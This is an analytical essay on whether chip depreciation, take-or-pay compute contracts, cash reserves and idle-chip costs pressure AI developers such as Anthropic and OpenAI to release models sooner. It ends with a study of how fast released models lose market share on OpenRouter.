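The yearly depreciation charge is not a cash payment, and for the H100 it adds up to $40,000 under either schedule. It also doesn't change the owner's US tax bill, because tax law has its own depreciation schedules. The charge could therefore affect when a developer releases a model only if people base decisions on the reported figures.

A long useful life should make those people feel less pressure, at least at first. If an H100 is depreciated over six years instead of three, its charge is half as large in each of the first three years. If Burry is right, reported profits are too high, and managers who steer by them feel less pressure than the real costs would justify. His $176 billion therefore implies less pressure to hurry releases in 2026, not more. The pressure would come later, when growth slowed or a company revised its estimate of how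 long its chips last. Cutting the life of a two-year-old chip from six years to four, for instance, would double its yearly charge to $13,333.

Profit targets are probably the most likely way for the accounts to affect a release date, though only in narrow circumstances. Suppose releasing a model a quarter earlier adds $1 billion to that quarter's profit. It adds the same amount whether the quarter's depreciation is $5 billion or $6 billion, so depreciation by itself is no reason to release earlier. But if the company has promised a certain profit and the extra $1 billion of depreciation leaves it just short, an early release might close the gap.

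Depreciation affects the targets that companies give investors. When Meta (2025) announced the longer life for its servers, its outlook for the year already included the expected saving of about $2.9 billion. In July 2026, Meta (2026) told investors to expect a higher operating income than in 2025, although operating income in the latest quarter had fallen by 8%. Depreciation and amortisation (the equivalent charge for intangible assets) had risen from $4.3 billion to $6.4 billion, but this rise was only about 13% of the increase in total costs. Depreciation will rise further, because Meta's assets under construction nearly doubled in 2025, to $50.5 billion, and a company starts depreciating equipment only when it puts it into service. But a company can protect its profit without hurrying a model, for example by cutting jobs. Meta cut thousands of jobs in May 2026, though its results do not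 link the cuts to depreciation.

Pressure from share prices is harder to trace to depreciation, because investors also watch cash. Amazon (2026) reported an operating margin of 13.9% for the third quarter, its highest ever, and its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading. Some of its results had missed analysts' forecasts, but *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) also points to worry about the cash Amazon was spending on AI. Over the previous twelve months, its capital spending had exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion, and changing the assumed useful life of its chips would not change that figure.

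Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% the same week, after the company missed forecasts for both revenue and operating profit, according to ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026). Depreciation reduces operating profit, so it may have contributed to the fall. But Alphabet disclosed weaker growth and heavier cash spending at the same time, so the effect of depreciation can't be isolated from the share price.

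Depreciation could also affect how much testing a team does, through the price the team is charged for computing power. Google and Meta own most of the chips their developers use, and such companies may charge each team for chip time. If the price were based on depreciation and running costs, an hour on Zeoli's H100 would cost a team $1.49 with an assumed useful life of six years and $2.57 with three. A safety team with a fixed budget could run over 70% more tests at the lower price. If the company instead charged its teams what an outside customer would pay, the assumed useful life would not affect the price. This effect on testing is plausible but hard to check from outside, because companies generally keep their internal prices private.

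The prices outside customers pay are easier to see, and they do not follow the depreciation recorded in company accounts. H100 rental prices rose in 2026, while the useful lives in the large owners' accounts stayed the same. This matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing power.

Depreciation might also affect when companies buy chips, since assuming a longer life makes a purchase look cheaper in its early years. Amazon, which shortened the assumed life of some equipment, plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, 72% more than in 2025. Meta, which lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers, spent 67% more on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. This rough comparison can't settle the question, because many other factors affect spending at both companies, but it doesn't suggest that the longer life led to faster buying.

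The evidence is better that cash and supply affect the timing of spending. Oracle says it can adjust the timing of discretionary capital spending to suit its liquidity and access to financing. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

Even where useful lives and purchases change together, the purchasing plan may well determine the useful life. Accounting rules require a company to base the useful life on how long it expects to use the equipment, so a company that decides to replace its chips sooner should shorten their useful life. A long useful life could slightly discourage early replacement, because it leaves more value in the accounts to write off when the company retires a chip, but Amazon still retired the equipment for which it took its $920 million charge.

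## How fixed payments reach the developers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so their contracts determine how much they lose when chip values fall. The chips' owner bears nearly all of the risk if the developer can cancel at short notice, but a developer that has to pay for five years whatever happens bears most of it.

### Who loses if demand falls

Suppose a developer signs a three-year take-or-pay contract for a chip at $3 an hour, and the market rent drops to $2 after a year (both prices are invented). The developer keeps paying $3, so over the remaining two years it pays about $17,500 more per chip than a rival that rents at the new price. The cloud company that owns the chip loses nothing until the contract ends, unless the developer stops paying. If a shortage had instead raised the rent to $4, the developer would have saved the same amount.

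A developer that leases chips rents particular machines, often for most of the time in which they lose their value. Anthropic has started leasing chips and placing them in data centres that other companies run for it, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the leases run for five years and that the rent comes to $125.2 billion before interest. The 40-gigabyte A100 lost 84% of its launch price in a little under six years. If today's chips follow a similar path, they will have lost most of their value by the time the leases end.

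Developers commit to buildings and power supplies for longer. Some of Anthropic's power and data centre agreements run for 20 years, with payments that rise every year and no cap on the fuel costs it must cover, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Over a term that long, Anthropic could replace its chips three times and still owe money on the original site.

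Loans put the risk on the chips' owner first. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave use their chips as security for borrowing, as Tom's Hardware's *GPU depreciation could be the next big crisis coming for AI hyperscalers* describes, and they typically have three to five years to repay. The length of the loan matters a great deal. Zeoli's $40,000 H100 earned about $12,000 a year above running costs at a rent of $2.35 an hour, and would earn about $8,000 at $1.70. Suppose its owner borrowed $30,000 of the price at 10% interest, to repay in equal monthly instalments (the loan terms are invented):

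| Length of loan | Yearly repayment | Left over at $2.35 an hour | Left over at $1.70 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $11,600 | $400 | –$3,600 |
| Four years | $9,100 | $2,900 | –$1,100 |
| Five years | $7,600 | $4,400 | $400 |

At the lower rent, an owner with a three-year loan could default on a chip that is still well worth running. The lender could seize and sell the chip, and would bear any loss beyond the owner's own $10,000. This is the clearest case in which an owner must earn back a chip's cost within a few years.

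An owner can avoid the danger by signing a developer to a contract that lasts as long as the loan. The lender then relies on the developer's promise to pay, and the developer takes the first loss if demand falls. Global Data Center Hub compares this to a retail chain signing a 20-year lease on a mall before it is built, so that the builder can use the lease to get a bank loan.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a *Wall Street Journal* conference in November 2025 that uncertainty about how fast chips lose value makes it more expensive to borrow money to buy them. She also suggested that a government guarantee could lower the cost of borrowing and let companies borrow a larger share of the chips' price, but soon afterwards wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one. Her remarks support the idea that chip depreciation raises developers' costs, but she did not address whether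 it changes when developers release models.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The most detailed public account of a developer's obligations is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 14 times that of a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases. At least $389.9 billion of that was for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and much of it is take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

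Other published totals are higher because they count more. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) includes equipment leases and finds that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of the value. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts signed contracts at their maximum value. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a round number for everything. Anthropic published its own total a week after the prospectus, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) explains what that total covers.

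| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Future cloud purchases | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of commitments, plus an estimated $125–150 billion of computing in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven cloud contracts and equipment leases | Tully |
| $671.5 billion | Signed computing contracts at their maximum value, without data centre leases | AIStockWire |
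| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases | Kahn |
| Roughly $800 billion | All computing commitments, rounded | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including leases that have not started and deals signed after 30 September | EconoTimes |
| $900.9 billion | The same, updated on 10 November | AIStockWire |

The $518 billion that Mark reports falls within this range. Even the largest figure leaves out arrangements with no fixed price, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150–175 billion.

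Most of these commitments are new. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not started. By the end of June 2026, the purchase commitments had grown to about $265.6 billion and the leases to about $321.4 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub. Anthropic explains that it has to arrange computing power 12 to 18 months before it can use it, that it has underestimated its needs in the past, and that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply.

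The payment dates are a better measure of the pressure on Anthropic than the totals. It expects to pay $69.8 billion in the year from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion a quarter. About half of the $895.4 billion falls due by the end of 2030, and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, payments average about $9.7 billion a month, compared with third-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion a month.

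Anthropic may never have to pay about $213.8 billion of its commitments, which belongs to arrangements that one side can end or that depend on conditions such as a supplier finding finance. For example, $34.9 billion of its commitment to Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). But only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls in the first year, so these arrangements give Anthropic little room to cut its next bills. If a supplier fails, Anthropic also loses computing power it was counting on.

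### The SpaceX contract

Anthropic can leave its agreements to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX long before they expire. It agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on terms that extend into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity in December 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for the first agreement and March 2027 for the second. Anthropic could therefore leave both by the end of May, having paid at most $18.6 billion from December onwards, less than a sixth of the $120.5 billion.

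Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said SpaceX had asked for the contract's short term. SpaceX also told US regulators that it could easily find other uses for the capacity because computing power was scarce. During a shortage, the right to cancel lets an owner move to a customer who will pay more. If demand fell, Anthropic could cancel under the same clause, and SpaceX would have to find new customers for its chips.

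Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on this kind of flexible, short-term computing in the third quarter, about half of its total spending on computing and infrastructure. It says that this costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. It plans to replace short-term rentals with Anthropic Direct's leases as its new sites open. That should make each hour of computing cheaper, but it will also turn more of Anthropic's spending into fixed payments that it cannot avoid.

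### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that at the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver. That is about 4% of Anthropic's own purchase commitments on that date.

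Anthropic told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. This is strong evidence that fixed payments create pressure to sell more, but weaker evidence that they bring release dates forward, since a company can also raise revenue by finding new customers for an existing model or by adding computing power when demand exceeds supply. Anthropic has also offered businesses lower prices for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts make its income more predictable, which should reduce the pressure.

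New models do bring in much of the revenue growth, though. Anthropic attributes the increase in its third-quarter revenue to model and product releases that led people to use its services more. Contract discounts and lower prices on new model versions offset part of the gain, reducing revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter.

Some of Anthropic's funding also depends on commercial milestones, which an early release might help it reach. Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion, but made $20 billion of that conditional on such milestones, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. In the same agreement, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

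### When the cash runs out

A fixed bill becomes a reason to hurry mainly when a developer might run out of money before revenue catches up.

A hypothetical developer has $9 billion in cash and a fixed computing bill of $2 billion a month. In the first month, it has $1 billion of revenue left after paying all its other costs. The table shows its cash if that $1 billion grows by 6% a month, if it grows by 3% a month, and if a late release delays the 6% growth by three months.

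| End of month | 6% growth | 3% growth | 6% growth, three months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6.2 billion | $6.1 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 6 | $4.0 billion | $3.5 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 9 | $2.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 11 | $2.0 billion | –$0.2 billion | –$0.1 billion |
| 12 | $1.9 billion | –$0.8 billion | –$0.5 billion |

With 6% growth, the developer can cover its bill from month 13, and its cash never falls below $1.9 billion. With 3% growth, it runs out of cash in month 11 and would have needed about $13.6 billion at the start to survive until revenue caught up. With the three-month delay, it also runs out of cash in month 11.

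Each month of delay uses up another $1 billion, so this developer can afford to wait one month but not two. If it had started with $12 billion and faced the same bill, it could have waited three months and still had $1.9 billion at its lowest point. A developer that can easily raise more money has the same protection as one with a larger reserve.

### Anthropic's reserves

Anthropic is a long way from running short of money. On 30 September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Together these sums are more than three times the $69.8 billion due in the first year.

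Anthropic's operations also generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, and it spent only $482 million on property and equipment, according to Tully. It reported a net loss of about $80 billion for the same period, but most of this was a non-cash accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic blamed this mainly on expensive short-term computing and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

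Cape Fear Advisors project that Anthropic's revenue over the next four quarters will be $81.7 billion if the recent slowdown continues, and $193.6 billion if it keeps growing at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic's operating costs apart from computing were about $7.6 billion in the third quarter, or some $30 billion a year. If the slowdown continues, these costs and the computing it has committed to buy would exceed its revenue by nearly $20 billion, less than a tenth of its reserves. This is a rough estimate, since some of the operating costs are not cash and Anthropic may buy more computing than it has committed to.

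A delay looks affordable relative to Anthropic's reserves. The company's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a late release had postponed that entire rise by one quarter, the lost revenue would have been about 2% of its present reserves. Anthropic might still be unwilling to give up $5.4 billion, but it could delay the release and still pay its suppliers.

The pressure could increase towards the end of the decade. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue. At that ratio, payments of $9.7 billion a month would require revenue of about $200 billion a year, roughly three times its third-quarter rate. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) also concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the commitments. Anthropic will be able to pay easily if growth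 continues, but it could struggle if demand for its products is close to its limit.

### OpenAI has less room

OpenAI's commitments are similar in size to Anthropic's, but its finances are much weaker. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and its suppliers' published documents do not show whether it can cancel $688 billion of this. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI has more or less freedom than Anthropic.

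OpenAI's spending plans have also grown. In February 2026 it told investors that it expected to spend around $600 billion on computing by 2030. By July the figure was about $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, though this may include infrastructure that the February figure left out. Over the same months, OpenAI lowered its forecast of the cash it would use up by 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion, because its partners are financing much of the construction.

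The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI will use roughly 80% more cash in 2026 than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. The company is trying to raise $20 billion, which would last about six months at the 2027 rate. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

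The 2027 forecast also assumes that revenue will triple, from about $35 billion to $105 billion. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, so revenue grew roughly 2.7-fold in 2026. If it only doubled in 2027 and OpenAI spent as much as planned, the company would use up about $75 billion instead of $40 billion. Of the two developers, OpenAI is much closer to the point where a few months' delay could matter to its survival.

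OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds during a quarter in which it had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion. A shortage of cash clearly did not force it to release the model, although with more money it might have held back other models, or held them back for longer.

Suppliers may also be reluctant to enforce their contracts strictly. All of Oracle's $300 billion comes from OpenAI, so Oracle would lose a great deal if OpenAI collapsed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic. Such suppliers might well prefer to let a developer postpone some payments, particularly if no other customers were waiting for the chips. The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates in early December 2026. If that continues, suppliers will find it harder to replace a developer that cannot pay, and developers that signed contracts during the shortage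 will be paying more than the market rate.

### Google can wait more easily

Alphabet itself bears the risk of owning its chips, but it could still pay its bills if a Gemini model were late. It has income from advertising and other businesses, and at the end of June 2026 it was one of only two non-bank companies with more cash than Anthropic, according to Williams.

Google can rent its chips to a competitor. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. This passes part of the risk of owning chips from Google to Anthropic, though Google would have to find other uses for the capacity if Anthropic could not pay.

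Google still faces an opportunity cost when it delays a release, and it may also want to release quickly to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. But if fixed payments were the main reason for hurried releases, Google should be noticeably more patient than OpenAI.

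## What happens to the chips while a finished model waits

A finished model is only a set of weights in storage, so the chips that trained it can do other work while people test it. A delayed release therefore doesn't have to leave the developer's chips idle, which would be very expensive.

### What an idle hour costs

The owner of a chip can spread its cost over the hours in which it does paid or useful work:

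cost per used hour = purchase price ÷ (life in years × 8,760 × utilisation) + running cost per used hour

Utilisation is the share of the year's 8,760 hours in which the chip is busy. The table applies the formula to the $40,000 H100 from Zeoli's example, assuming it costs $0.40 an hour to run.

| Life of the chip | Busy 50% of the time | Busy 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | $3.44 | $2.57 |
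| Six years | $1.92 | $1.49 |

At 70% utilisation, a chip that lasts three years works for 18,396 hours, so each working hour has to cover $2.17 of the purchase price, compared with $3.04 at 50%. The true gap is probably a little wider, because the owner pays for data centre space even when the chip is idle.

The shorter a chip's life, the less idle time its owner can afford. At a rent of $2.35 an hour, a chip that lasts six years covers its full cost if customers use it for 39% of the hours, while a chip that lasts three years has to be in use for 78% of them.

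Once the owner has bought the chip, though, an idle hour costs them the rent the chip could have earned, minus any running costs saved. At the same rent, that loss is between $1.95 and $2.35, whatever the chip's purchase price.

### What the chips do after training

When pre-training ends, a developer can use most of the chips to train its next model, run experiments or serve older models to customers. It still needs some of them for post-training and safety tests on the finished model.

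Moving work between chips is not always easy, because software written for one kind may run badly on another, and chips installed to serve customers may lack the fast network links that a large training run needs. Anthropic uses four kinds of chip, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Forlini reports that the company spent years building software to assign work among them, which should make it easier to keep chips busy when plans change.

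What happens to the chips also depends on the developer's contract. A developer that rents by the hour can give chips back while it waits, but one with a take-or-pay contract has a strong reason to use them for something else, because it pays for them either way. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* describes utilisation of existing data centres as high, which suggests that companies usually find other uses for their chips.

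### Research takes most of Anthropic's computing power

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn reports $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure used in research. The research figure alone exceeds the total, so it probably includes other research costs, such as salaries. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the share of spending used to serve customers at less than a third.

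The $2.4 billion is 27% of the total, which is consistent with Downing's estimate. Kahn also reports that this cost had risen by 135% in a year, so the split for 2025 can be estimated.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Research and any other use | $1.3 billion | $6.5 billion |
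| Share for research and any other use | 56% | 73% |

These are shares of spending, and the split in chip-hours may differ because Anthropic pays more for some chips than for others. Even so, nearly three quarters of its computing budget went to work that could continue while a finished model waited for release. That share grew even though Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold in the same year.

The best comparison for OpenAI is Epoch AI's estimate that research and training took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that, in OpenAI's own accounts for that year, close to half of the $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. This does not show how OpenAI used what it bought. If Epoch AI is right, a larger share of OpenAI's chips depends on having a model that customers want.

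### A month's wait on 100,000 chips

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each. Over a 30-day month it pays $180 million, whether it releases its new model on the first day or is still testing it on the last. If all the chips do useful work during the wait, the wait adds nothing to the cost of chips.

Now suppose the developer has reserved a fifth of the chips for the launch, and they stand idle until then. The bill for the month is still $180 million, but only the $36 million spent on the idle chips is a cost of waiting.

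Reserving a fifth of the chips, or 20,000, is a pessimistic assumption. If the developer divided its chips as Anthropic divides its spending, it would use about 27,000 to serve all its existing customers, so the reserve would be about three quarters of that number.

### The sunk-cost objection

An economist would object that only the income the developer gives up by waiting should affect the release date. The developer owes the $180 million whether or not it waits, and if it owns the chips, they lose value either way.

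Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, so it earned nearly $7 for each dollar it spent on serving. By this rough estimate, a chip rented for $2.50 an hour brings in about $17 an hour when it serves customers.

Suppose 30,000 of the 100,000 chips serve customers and the rest do research. The older model earns $15 per chip-hour and the new one would earn $18 (both figures are invented). The table shows what the developer has left after paying for its chips in a month when the new model is on sale and in a month when it is still unreleased.

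| Rent per chip-hour | Monthly chip bill | Left over with the new model on sale | Left over while it waits | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $180 million | $208.8 million | $144.0 million | $64.8 million |
| $5.00 | $360 million | $28.8 million | –$36.0 million | $64.8 million |

Doubling the rent turns a profitable month of waiting into a loss, but the developer gives up $64.8 million in income by waiting in both cases. It may recover some of this income later, depending on how quickly rivals overtake the model.

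Anthropic now also has more reason to worry about sales lost to a delay than about the price of chips, because its spending on computing has fallen relative to its revenue. In the first quarter of 2025 it spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. By the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents.

The objection is correct about how a well-informed company with plenty of money should choose a release date, but real companies may run short of cash, misjudge how much capacity they will need, or let past spending influence them.

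### Debts with fixed dates

In the table's second row, the developer has to find $36 million to get through the month. If it cannot borrow that much, the size of the chip bill does affect its decision about when to release the model. This is a weak reason for Anthropic to hurry, because it has large reserves, but OpenAI has less financial room to wait.

The companies that own the chips can be in more danger. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk was not neutral, because his company SpaceX competes with many of those companies to rent out chips. Even if he is right, a neocloud's debts put pressure on the release date mainly when a developer with a fixed contract might be unable to pay.

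### Capacity built for one launch

Developers have to arrange computing power long before they know exactly when a model will be ready. If a large block of chips arrives in March for a model that comes out in June, the developer may pay for three months of capacity it does not need.

A developer wastes less money if it learns of the delay early. If it has planned for a month of testing, it can keep the 20,000 chips on other work until the last week. Leaving them idle for that week costs $8.4 million, instead of $36 million for the whole month. A failed test just before the launch is more expensive, because the developer has already cleared the chips and has nothing else ready to run on them.

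While a finished model waits for release, its developer could still use the idle chips for research, including training the next model. Suppose that model would take 70,000 chips four months to train. Adding 20,000 idle chips for the first month would finish training about nine days sooner, if the work divided perfectly between the chips.

Anthropic is trying to avoid acquiring chips too early. Under Anthropic Direct, it secures data centre space first and commits to the five-year chip leases only when it is more certain what it needs. This should reduce, but not eliminate, the risk that a late model leaves it with thousands of idle chips.

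### Weak demand for older models

If customers have lost interest in a developer's older models, serving those models will not keep its chips busy. A new release might then be the only way to bring in enough customers to keep them busy.

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 is a useful test because its models had become less competitive. Mowshowitz writes that the company "struggled in Q3 relative to OpenAI and others", and blames this partly on a period of weaker models. Its revenue grew by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in the previous quarter.

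Disappointing models may have slowed Anthropic's sales, but the company does not seem to have had many idle chips. That quarter, it spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term computing, which it says it buys when demand is high. It earned less per dollar spent on computing than in the second quarter, but it attributes this to the price of that short-term capacity.

A single quarter during a shortage cannot show what would happen if demand were weak. Anthropic was also still growing quickly, and a developer whose older models were losing customers would have a much stronger reason to hurry.

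### Managers who do not ignore sunk costs

In experiments, people often let past spending influence their decisions. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked people to imagine running an airline that was developing a plane invisible to radar, when a rival had just brought out a better one. Of those who read that the company had already spent most of the project's budget, 85% chose to spend the rest on finishing the plane. When the question did not mention past spending, only 17% chose to spend the same amount on it.

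The researchers also sold theatre season tickets, charging each buyer either full price or a discounted price at random. Buyers who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, although everyone held the same ticket. The difference had largely disappeared by the second half.

*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) also provides evidence from real companies, using takeovers in which the buyer had agreed to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose before the deal closed, the buyer paid more for reasons unrelated to the business it was buying. Buyers that paid more were less likely to sell the business later. Moving from the lower to the upper quarter of these price changes reduced the rate of sales by 8–9%. The effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who had made the deal was still in charge.

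None of this research is about AI developers, and it does not directly show that sunk costs make companies release products sooner. The airline and takeover results are about refusing to give up on something expensive. The closest equivalent in AI is a manager who insists on releasing a costly model after it has failed its safety tests. OpenAI declined to do this with GPT-6.1 Astra.

The theatre result is closer to the worry about chips, since managers who have just paid a lot for chips may be especially keen to use them. But they can use them to train another model. Sunk costs are therefore probably more dangerous when a company is deciding whether to release a model at all than when it is deciding whether to release it in March or June.

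### Shortage and glut

When computing power is scarce, a developer can usually find work for every chip, so delaying a finished model's release is less likely to leave any idle. But an idle chip wastes more money at such times, because someone else would pay a high rent for it.

Scarcity also makes developers reluctant to give up chips they do not currently need. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power and also compete with it. Forlini notes that Anthropic warned investors these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". A developer that returned capacity during a delay might be unable to get it back for the launch.

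Waiting to release a new model can cost much more in a glut. In the example above, the older model kept all 30,000 customer-serving chips busy, and a month's wait cost $64.8 million. If demand for the older model filled only 20,000 of those chips, the developer would earn $216 million a month. With a new model that filled all 30,000, it would still earn $388.8 million, so a month's wait would cost $172.8 million. The developer could recover some of this by using the idle chips for research, but renting them out would bring in little during a glut, even if its contract allowed that.

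A more efficient model can reverse this pattern. Suppose the new model gives the same answers at the same price as the old one but needs a third fewer chips for each answer. In a shortage, with customers waiting, the developer could sell 50% more answers from the same 30,000 chips, and a month's delay would cost it $162 million in revenue. In a glut, the developer would have no extra customers to serve, so efficiency alone would bring in no more revenue.

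For most of 2026, developers could easily find work for their chips, so idle capacity was a weak reason to hurry a release. But if the unsold servers and falling rents reported in early December are the start of a glut, developers with long contracts will find it harder to keep their chips busy without new models.

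## How fast a released model loses its market

A finished model can lose value while it waits for release, because rivals keep putting better ones on sale. In a study revised in December 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured how fast models already on the market lose value.

Their data come from OpenRouter, an online marketplace where app developers buy access to models from nearly every AI company through a single connection. Buyers can switch models by changing one line of code, and they pay the model developer's list price plus a small fee. The researchers rebuilt the weekly sales figures, mostly from 437 archived copies of the site's rankings. The figures cover 358 model versions from 41 model developers between February 2024 and October 2026.

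They estimated each version's revenue by multiplying its list price by the number of tokens it handled (tokens are the short pieces of text in which AI companies measure usage), then calculated its share of the revenue of all paid versions. They counted a version as frontier if its benchmark results put it in the top 10% of versions on sale in the week it arrived, and followed 62 such versions for at least 26 weeks each.

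Buyers take a few weeks to adopt a new version, so the researchers measured its decline from four weeks after its first sales. From that point, the median frontier version lost half of its revenue share in 12 weeks and three quarters in 20. They estimated the loss over a full year at 96%.

The average decline in share was 0.07 log points a week. At that rate, a model keeps about 93% of its share after one week (e^(−0.07)) and about half after ten weeks (e^(−0.7)).

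Developers typically announce a version's retirement 11 months after release. By then, its share has fallen to 2.5% of its peak, and it has earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter.

### Who takes the lost share

A version's weights never change, and its list price rarely does, so the decline must come mainly from the other models on sale. It is hard to tell which ones. The four leading versions studied most closely each faced 48 to 74 comparable rival releases, more than one every two weeks. A version's share fell by an average of 0.26 log points in the four weeks after such a release, and by 0.24 in the rare four-week periods without one.

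The researchers instead looked at which products gained share. They took versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed, and assumed that these stayed equally attractive to buyers. If the group's combined share fell by 5% in a week, they assumed that competition alone would have reduced the share of any other unchanged version by 5% too. They then divided that 5% among the products that had become more attractive or had just entered the market.

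By this method, newer versions from rival developers took 84% of the share that frontier versions lost in their first year. The developer's own newer versions took 14%, and price changes on older models accounted for almost none of the loss. These figures are based on only 28 versions, and the rivals' part could plausibly be as low as 63%. The estimate for rivals drops to 53% if the comparison group contains only versions at least a year old, though few versions qualify. If buyers prefer to stay with a developer they already use, that developer's newer versions account for about a third of the decline, but rivals still account for more.

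*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which compares usage on OpenRouter in the 20 days before and after major releases, seems at first to contradict this. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much usage as the new model gained, and usage of rival models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 both gained many users without visibly taking them from other models.

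The two results can both be true. Customers may move to a developer's own new version at once but to rivals over many months. A new model that brings in new business also lowers every other model's share, even if none of them loses a customer, so "taking share" in the first study doesn't always mean taking sales from other models.

### The formula for the decline

Zhang and colleagues explain the speed of the decline with a standard model of how buyers choose between products. Each version has a weight that rises with its capability, and its share is its own weight divided by the sum of all the weights. When rivals improve, the sum grows, so a version that stays the same gets a smaller share:

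rate of decline = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ is how strongly buyers respond to capability, g is how fast rivals' capability grows, and s is the version's market share. The term (1 − s) appears because only the rest of the market is improving.

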